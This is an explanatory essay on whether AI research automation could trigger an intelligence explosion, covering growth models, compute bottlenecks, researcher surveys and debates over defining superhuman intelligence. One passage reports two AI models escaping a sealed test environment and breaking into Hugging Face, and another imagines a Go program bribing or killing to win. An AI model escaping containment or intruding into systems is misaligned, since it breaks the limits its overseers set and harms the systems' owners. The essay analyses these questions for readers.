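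The best-known measurement comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the density of a chip took over 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s. The doubling, known as Moore's law, continued at a steady rate because companies kept hiring more researchers.

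Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had already described a possible cause, the "complexity brake", in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to learn anything further. Allen and Greaves expected this to delay human-level software because they thought its makers would first have to understand how people think. Engineers have since built very capable systems without that understanding, so the brake has slowed software less than Allen and Greaves expected. It could still slow research done by AI, which also has to build on a growing body of earlier work.

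An AI system could absorb that earlier work much faster than a student can. Thorstad accepts that this would remove one cause of falling productivity, but he argues that the main cause is the problems themselves. Once someone has made the easy discoveries, only harder ones remain for later researchers, whether human or AI.

### From transistors to intelligence

In his most distinctive argument, Thorstad questions whether better chips have made computers proportionately more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. He asks anyone who believes this to explain what it means and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate ability to design machines.

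He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, programmers used exponentially more computing over the years, but results improved only linearly. If that is typical, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially.

For games, however, whether progress is linear depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithms of a player's underlying strength. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo, yet its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each decade. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how much a better machine speeds up the work of building the next one, which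 is what matters for an explosion.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to the leading arguments for an intelligence explosion. He argues that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

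Bostrom offered more detail, and Thorstad finds much of it plausible but too weak. For instance, Bostrom suggested that a system could improve quickly by reading a library the size of the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that people already have that library, and it has helped them only to a limited extent.

Bostrom's fastest model relies on the history of Moore's law. It assumes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months and that engineers' effort stays constant. The same effort then produces larger and larger gains, so in the model the system gets easier to improve as it gets better. Once the system also supplies the effort, growth runs away to infinity. Thorstad objects that Moore's law supports neither assumption, because the doubling was in chips, not intelligence, and it took a great increase in effort.

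### Harder problems, but more researchers

A simple growth model shows what these objections have to establish. Let A be AI capability, and suppose that

dA/dt = θA^p

This is the earlier equation for the stock of knowledge, with p in place of φ and θ (theta) setting the initial speed. As before, growth becomes infinite only if p is above 1. The new part is an explanation of where p comes from.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it from a standard economic model of research. (The authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.) They start with

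dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

where E is the size of the research workforce. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems, so E rises in proportion to A. Combining the two powers gives

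p = 1 + λ − β

The table below starts with A = 1 and θ = 1 a year.

| p | A after 1 year | A after 2.5 years | A after 4 years | Infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 19 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 55 | Never |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | 3,125 | At year 5 |

Ideas can be getting harder to find in all three rows. If λ is 0.7, for example, the rows correspond to β values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, all of which mean diminishing returns. In the last row, the workforce grows fast enough to make up for them. The rows are hard to tell apart at first, because after a year the fastest is only about a fifth ahead of the slowest.

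Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, applied this reply to the whole economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argued that standard models with diminishing returns still produce explosive growth if AI can do people's work, because a richer economy can build more AI workers. They considered such growth plausible but cautioned against high confidence in it. By their argument, a critic has to show how strong the diminishing returns are, not just that they exist.

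Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. Correcting Bostrom's model for the extra effort lowers p only from 2 to about 1.8, still far above the threshold.

Thorstad's case therefore depends mostly on his other point, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The reply is that the workforce can grow without machines becoming more intelligent, because cheaper computing makes it possible to run more copies. This works only if more copies help, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further and calls models of this kind a "labour explosion",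 because they don't represent a mind becoming more intelligent.

### How large are the returns?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), applied this reasoning to AI software, with the world's stock of chips held fixed. They asked whether the ratio

r = λ/β

is greater than 1, which is the same condition as p being greater than 1. From past progress in AI software, they judged that the feedback could well outrun diminishing returns once AI systems had fully automated the research. They also considered systems that shorten their own training time. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Eth and Davidson did not suggest that anyone could keep shortening it indefinitely.

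Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. On average across the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With that β, a fixed human workforce would make steady absolute gains, so its percentage growth would halve with each doubling of A. After full automation, p would be 1.39 and each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

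The estimates are too uncertain to answer the question. The 90 per cent intervals for the three fields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two include values at which progress would fade. The average λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume output less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speed would take nearly two years instead of 17 months.

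A more serious problem is that companies were rapidly adding chips during the period the estimates cover, so some of the apparent effect of more researchers may be due to more computing. Chan and colleagues recognise that this would make r too high. If computing accounted for half of λ, p would fall to about 0.7 and there would be no explosion.

Those calculations assume full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead asked whether the feedback is strong enough today. They looked for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Three quantities decide whether this happens:

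- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much AI capability improves when algorithms do
- how much research effort rises when AI capability improves

The product of the three has to be greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings an equal percentage increase in efficiency. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On past trends, algorithms must become about 15 per cent more efficient to gain one point. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

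Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The early coding tools had no clear benefit, while Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. The researchers concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

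The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much such tools help them and labour is only one input to research. Correcting this would strengthen the conclusion. But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list Ho's estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of training, become ten times as efficient each year. Using ten instead of three lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now rising that much faster, each unit of it achieves less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher.

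The calculation does avoid one of Thorstad's difficulties, because it doesn't need a natural scale for intelligence. Changing the scale of the index changes two of the three quantities in opposite directions and leaves their product the same.

### Do chips and experiments cap the gain?

Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In a 2008 essay with that title, he argued that no mind could work out how to stop ageing this way, because biologists have to run experiments on living things and wait for the results.

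AI research avoids the longest delays in Kelly's objection, because its experiments are computer programs. To test a new training method, researchers train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. But these experiments use a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If a company suddenly gained millions of artificial researchers but no extra chips, most of those researchers might be unable to run experiments.

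Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million human researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. They calculate this from two estimates: the chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's daily work. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's models. It also uses the chips to run researchers, and chips used this way cannot run experiments at the same time.

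In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion.

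Better algorithms would not remove this limit. If they cut the compute needed for all training to a tenth, a company could train a model that would previously have needed ten times as much compute. But its experiments would also have to become ten times as large, so the same chips could run no more of them than before.

The opposing view is that small experiments are often enough. Researchers have already found patterns that let them predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones, and artificial researchers might find better ways to do this. They could also choose their experiments more carefully, or look for improvements that need no experiments. If they succeed, millions of extra researchers would be very useful even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

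Evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, favours the more cautious view. It suggests that algorithms for the first and longest stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore work only when there is enough computing to take advantage of them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

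capability = T × (the smaller of A and T)

where T is training computing and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. However, companies may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected their stock of chips to keep growing. With fixed chips, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds.

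The stock of chips is not fixed either. It has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This adds a second feedback loop, though a slower one, because companies also have to build factories and power stations. Local opposition can slow it further, and led American developers to cancel at least twenty data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

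Besides computing, another possible bottleneck is that AI systems may be good at improving some parts of training and poor at others. If two parts each use half of the computing and AI improves only one of them, the total computing needed can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining part. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities might accelerate on their own, because a program can check quickly whether code runs faster, while judging a new medicine or a business plan takes much longer. Algorithms could then improve explosively without comparable progress in science.

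A self-improvement loop can also sustain itself for a while and then stop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of systems to the next when the ratio is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. In one version of the model, progress gets harder at the rate 2/(1 − x), where x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach. If the feedback has a constant strength of 4, the ratio starts at 2, falls to 1 halfway to the limit and is only 0.4 when x reaches 0.8. Improvement therefore amplifies itself for the first half of the way and then loses strength, unless someone discovers a new approach that moves the limit.

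Burtsev also shows that spending more on research can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress alone is not evidence of self-amplification. Improvements that spread between laboratories can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. Estimates based on one company, like those from Anthropic's staff, could miss this effect.

### What AI researchers expect

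Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but in 16 interviews the researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

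Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and most expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. This resembles the worry that many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, people at the companies said they had watched one supposed barrier after another fall, and academics pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. Both explanations could be true, but neither is evidence about the size of r.

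Field and colleagues did not choose the 25 researchers at random. They invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews therefore show which arguments well-informed people find persuasive, but not how common each opinion is in the field. The interviewers read out a definition of an intelligence explosion that included "exponential growth", which in the growth model requires only that p equal 1, so someone could accept that such an explosion is possible without expecting p to exceed 1.

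At about the same time, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked forecasters the narrower question of whether growth in effective computing, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predictions, put it at 8 per cent.

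## Is "more intelligent than humans" a coherent idea?

The growth models of AI research represent capability as one number that rises over time, and Good's recursion requires each machine to be more intelligent than its designer. Some critics deny that such a number exists. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, a machine can outperform people at some and not others, and there may be no definite point at which it becomes more intelligent than humans.

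Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, argued that writers on superintelligence, including Bostrom, rely on a misleading picture of intelligence. They draw it as a line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end. Anyone can extend such a line past the genius. Kelly compared the picture to a ladder and thought it was wrong about animals and people as well as machines.

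Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter used the same image in July 2026, when they disputed Altman's claim that the Singularity was under way. They argued in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They wrote that AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting contracts but is hopeless at some things any child can do.

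The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint after hearing Chalmers lecture in New York. He wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and had answered questions about intelligence by switching to an unspecified quantity called "G". The first objection applies only to the lecture, because Chalmers's 2010 article defines all three terms. But the definitions compare systems by their intelligence, and Chalmers admitted there that they make no sense unless intelligence exists and people can compare it between systems.

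### Two systems and two tasks

Suppose system A scores 90 at proving theorems and 40 at designing experiments, while system B scores 60 and 80. If both tasks count equally, B leads 70 to 65. If theorems get a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, A leads 75 to 66. They tie when theorems get four sevenths of the weight, or about 57 per cent.

The question of whether A or B is more intelligent has no answer until we specify a purpose, because nothing about A or B determines which weights are right. A mathematics department would have good reason to choose A, and a biology laboratory to choose B.

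Good's definition avoids the problem because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at *all* intellectual activities, so it ranks higher under any weights. A system C that scored 95 and 85 would beat both A and B however much each task counted. It would also win if the judges compared only each system's worst result. The two scores need not be in the same units, since C is ahead on each task.

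In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. He takes "increasing an agent's intelligence" to mean raising it on at least one of them without lowering it on any other, a relation usually called dominance. Kelly could therefore be right that intelligence is not a single ladder, and "more intelligent than any human" would still have a clear meaning.

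Riemer and Peter argue that people and machines are too different to compare, because human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs. Dominance also answers part of this objection. A chess program and a grandmaster choose their moves in very different ways, but a match between them still settles who plays better.

The drawback is that hardly anything meets Good's standard. A machine that revolutionised physics would fail if it wrote poor limericks. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of beating the best human at any given activity, and each result were independent of the others, its chance of winning at all of 100 activities would be 37 per cent, and at all of 500 it would be under 1 per cent. The more activities intellectual life is divided into, the more likely the machine is to fail at one or more of them.

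### Better at most things

A machine that surpasses people at most activities, but not all, can still rank above them overall. Suppose a machine scores 90 on each of nine tasks and 40 on a tenth, while a person scores 60 on each of the nine and 80 on the tenth. The machine has the higher weighted average unless the tenth task gets more than three sevenths of the total weight, about 43 per cent. Few people would give one task in ten that much weight without a special reason, so the ranking is fairly secure even though the machine does not score higher on every task.

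Comparing averages, however, makes sense only if strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. If the ten tasks are steps in a single project, and the worst step limits the result, the machine's project scores 40 and the person's 60, despite the machine's lead on nine tasks. If the person took over the tenth step, the score would rise to 80, higher than either could reach alone.

Which weaknesses matter varies from field to field. A machine that cannot pick up an unfamiliar object would be seriously handicapped in a chemistry laboratory but not in pure mathematics. So the claim of a handover is easier to state for one field at a time. For example, "Would correct and important proofs keep appearing if every mathematician stopped work?" is a clear question that can be answered without an overall ranking of minds. But believers who define the handover this way give up a single date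 for the Singularity, since machines could take over mathematics decades before they took over medicine.

### A formula for intelligence

Someone might hope to find weights that are not a matter of taste. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter proposed some in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, this becomes

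Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing actions on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could run.
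- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that runs it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. It halves with each extra bit in the environment's program, so an environment with a 30-bit program counts about a million times as much as one with a 50-bit program. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that nothing in the formula refers to people. This would address Dennett's worry about human-centred measures.

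Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter candidate. Some candidates never finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and suggested replacing K with a quantity that also counts running time, so that a search could give up on slow programs.

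*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Scientific research is a complex environment, so an agent could get much better at research and gain almost nothing on this scale.

The most damaging problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in or, in the technical version, on the choice of a reference machine to run it. Suppose we compare systems A and B again, with their scores divided by 100, in only two environments. If the shortest program in one language is 10 bits long for the theorem environment and 12 for the experiment environment, theorems count four times as much as experiments, and A wins by 0.80 to 0.64. If the lengths in another language are 12 and 10, experiments count four times as much as theorems, and B wins by 0.76 to 0.50. These figures are weighted averages;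 the scores in Legg and Hutter's formula would be much smaller but in the same proportion.

The choice of language matters here because an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. Changing the language alters that program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes, such as compressing a file of several gigabytes. But an extra 20 bits divides an environment's weight by about a million, and a program that translates one language into another can easily run to thousands of bits.

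Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the problem was much worse and concluded that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective". They also proved that every policy, or rule for choosing actions, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some.

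A chess program that resigns on its first move illustrates the proof. E contains an environment that gives a large reward for resigning on the first move and nothing for anything else, and there the program outscores every grandmaster who plays on. Dominance therefore never holds over all computable environments. Dominance works for Good because he compared machines with people only on intellectual activities that people engage in.

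*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the reference machine can be chosen to bring an agent's score arbitrarily close to its result in any single environment. Combined with Leike and Hutter's proof, this means that if two agents ever get different results, some reference machine ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The program that resigns can therefore rank as more intelligent than the world champion.

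Requiring a simple reference machine, perhaps the one with the fewest internal states, does not settle the choice, because someone still has to define "simple". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that one such proposal "just pushes the choice" back to another reference machine. The formula still defines precisely what it would mean to be good at many things, but someone has to decide which things count.

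### Does general intelligence exist?

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people think their intelligence is general, but it is highly specialised. For example, he said they are terrible at chess because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis argued that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that people invented chess, even if they play it imperfectly.

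Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They replied to Hassabis that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is very good for a human but poor compared with programs that are not hard to write.

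Hassabis's definition does seem too generous. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory and the right program can also compute anything computable, so generality in this sense does not distinguish a brilliant system from a useless one. The important difference is how much a system can learn with the time and data it has. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend measuring roughly that, by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

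They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under these theorems, roughly, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, suppose someone sees two binary digits and has to guess a third. Of the eight possible three-digit strings, the rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. If all eight strings are equally likely, neither rule is better than tossing a coin. But if the digits record wet and dry days, and wet weather tends to last, repeating the last digit will usually do better.

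The theorems show that no method succeeds without some assumption about the problems it will meet. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that an AI cannot be best at everything, and Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But the theorems are no reason to doubt that machines could beat people at every problem people care about, because those problems are a small and highly patterned selection. People also do no better than chance when their performance is averaged over all possible problems, yet they have been able to do science.

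Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that learning one task does not help with the others, but someone who learns algebra also gets better at physics, accounting and engineering. How much AI systems gain from such overlaps is a practical question that the theorems do not settle.

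LeCun's side of the dispute gives little reason to think that machines won't overtake people. If human abilities are a narrow product of evolution, machines have more room to exceed them. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field should aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. This is Good's dominance, except that the machine has to be able to learn each task rather than perform it straight away, and only important tasks count. Someone still has to decide which tasks are important, but a machine that met this definition could surely do research.

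### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers meant his argument to work even if there is no single thing called intelligence. It needs only two abilities, which he called G and H. G is any ability for which the proportionality thesis holds. H is an ability people care about, such as the ability to do science, that eventually rises if G rises far enough. Chalmers concluded that if people can build a system with more G than they have, both G and H will explode unless something intervenes.

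He made the first condition exact. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. People must be able to create a system with more G than their own, and after that, whenever one system in the series has more G than another,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

where a is the system with more. If people have a G of 100 and create a system with 120, that system must be able to create one with at least 144. If it could manage only 130, the condition would fail, even though 130 is still an improvement.

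If G grows by 20 per cent a generation, it increases a hundredfold in 26 generations and a thousandfold in 38. So if H depended only weakly on G, and a useful gain in H required a thousandfold increase in G rather than a hundredfold one, the gain would arrive 12 generations later. If H levelled off before then, the gain would never arrive.

This is a good reply to Kelly because it doesn't rank whole minds. Even if there were no ladder of intelligence, G might still explode. Pigliucci's complaint still applies in a different form, because Chalmers stated precisely what G has to do but did not establish that any real ability does it. Some candidates are therefore worth trying.

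Chess ability doesn't qualify, because a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. Programming ability, which Chalmers himself suggested, is more promising, because better programmers write better programs, and some programs write programs. But building a more capable AI also involves choosing experiments, interpreting the results and noticing when a test is misleading. A system might score 90 at writing code and 40 at choosing experiments, so we would again have to decide how to weight the abilities within G. Chalmers allowed for several abilities that amplify one another, which is probably closer to how research works, but the slowest of them could then hold back the rest.

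A more promising approach is to define G by results, such as how little computing a system needs to train a successor that passes a fixed examination. This definition gives a single number and does not mention intelligence. It also suits Chalmers's condition, which compares ratios and so needs a scale on which "twice as much" means something, as it does for computing but not for most test scores. The examination would have to be broad enough to matter and hard enough that later systems could not all pass it easily. Researchers could then measure whether such a quantity amplifies itself. Cunningham and colleagues made an early attempt at a similar measurement when they calculated that the feedback loop in AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

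### Do abilities rise together?

Chalmers's second condition, the link between G and H, would be easy to meet if all abilities tended to improve together. They do to some extent in people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, or general intelligence (unrelated to Chalmers's G). Some critics regard *g* as a product of the statistical method. Chalmers warned that even if *g* is real, the correlations found among people might not hold among machines.

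Observers in 2026 mostly described the abilities of AI systems as uneven. Bostrom told Business Insider that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but could not keep learning as it worked. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he compared AI to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Riemer and Peter gave an example from the same month, in which two of OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The experience did not change the models, because training had already fixed their internal settings.

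This combination hardly ever occurs in people, since anyone capable of breaking into a well-defended computer system would normally remember how they did it. It is a real example of two abilities that go together in people but not in machines. The missing memory matters for research too, because a scientist spends months learning from failed attempts. Written notes can replace some of that memory, and developers can include the lessons of one model's work in the training of the next. Chalmers's recursion requires only that each generation be able to build a better one, so a lack of learning within a generation need not stop it. Riemer and Peter answer that people still start and manage every such round of training.

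LeCun sees a pattern in machines' uneven abilities. Computers mastered calculus and chess decades ago, but robots still cannot match a cat's physical skills. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over a very long time, so they feel easy to people but are hard to engineer. If that is right, machines should be slower to take over fields that depend on skilled physical work than fields that consist mostly of working with symbols.

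These are descriptions by well-informed people, none of whom measured how strongly different abilities are linked. Riemer and Peter offer no data for their claim about what children can do. Rising scores on many tests would not settle the matter either. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies grow together because both increase with age, but neither causes the other. Similarly, AI companies have been adding computing power, data and researchers all at once, which could raise scores on unrelated abilities. A fairer test would be to compare models of similar age and cost to see whether those better at programming are also better at, say, designing experiments. It would be better still to train a system on programming alone and check whether its other abilities improved.

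### Two senses of "intelligence"

Even someone who settles on a definition may not keep to it. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for regarding superintelligence as dangerous uses the word in two senses. They set out the case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
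2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the first premise means *general* intelligence of the human kind, only more of it. This includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the second premise, they say, it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They think that each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but that the conclusion does not follow from them.

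Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to people who fear such systems, it might work out that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone, yet it would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so broadly about means would not also think about ends.

Häggström answers that it need not stop. The program could consider the idea that some things matter more than Go and reject it. Intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, which is why a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For a system whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" just means "more wins", so the claim that something else is better is false by the system's own standard. On this account, all intelligence is instrumental and the two premises are consistent. Häggström recognises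 that his answer is less secure if there are moral truths that hold whatever an agent's goals are, since a superintelligence might discover and act on them.

The disagreement is mostly about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, as Müller and Cannon do not dispute that it is a realistic prospect. A machine that thought deeply about ethics and gave up its original goals could take over scientific progress just as completely as one whose only goal was to make paperclips. At most, reflection adds a way for the handover to fail, because such a machine might conclude that it should leave research to people.

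Müller and Cannon's distinction between instrumental and general intelligence matters for who directs research. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the commander of an army, who has to keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could still make many decisions. If people told it to eliminate malaria, it could choose between a vaccine and a new insecticide, pick the proteins to study, and abandon projects that were going badly. But people would have chosen the goal, and they could give the machine a different one the following year. Only a machine that could also revise its own goals could decide which goals science should pursue.

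## Would it be progress if no human could understand it?

A machine that set its own goals for science might also reach results that its makers could not understand. Vinge had faced this problem as a novelist and expected something like this. He wrote that science fiction authors increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

People might be unable to predict what comes after the Singularity, or unable to understand it even after it arrived. The first problem is normal, since, as the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out, nobody can foresee future discoveries in detail without already having made them. No one in 1800 could have predicted general relativity, but a gifted student of 1800 could have learned it from a modern teacher. Being unable to understand what comes after the Singularity would be more serious, because no teacher could help.

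Vinge's weakly superhuman mind is only faster than a person's, but it could still leave people far behind. At a million times human speed, a figure he used, it would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. Given enough time, people could in principle have all the same thoughts. But extra time might not give them the insights of a strongly superhuman mind, just as thinking faster would not give a dog human insights. This analogy works only if the gap between dogs and people is one of a series, with more gaps of the same kind above the human level.

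### Deutsch's universal explainers

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there are no more gaps of this kind. He called people "universal explainers" and held that they can understand anything that has an explanation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory.
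2. Minds are physical, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Whatever a superhuman mind does when it thinks is therefore a computation.
3. A person can follow the steps of any program with pencil and paper, so people are universal too.
4. A superhuman mind can therefore differ from a person's only in speed and memory.
5. So a person with enough time and memory could understand whatever that mind understands.

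The argument's weak point is its last step, the move to understanding. Suppose a clerk worked through a superhuman physicist's program by hand. After some centuries her papers would contain a new theory of gravity, but she would have learned only how to replace one symbol with another. John Searle used a similar case in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Deutsch's critics don't have to go that far, because the clerk herself doesn't understand the theory even if she, the rules and the paper together do.

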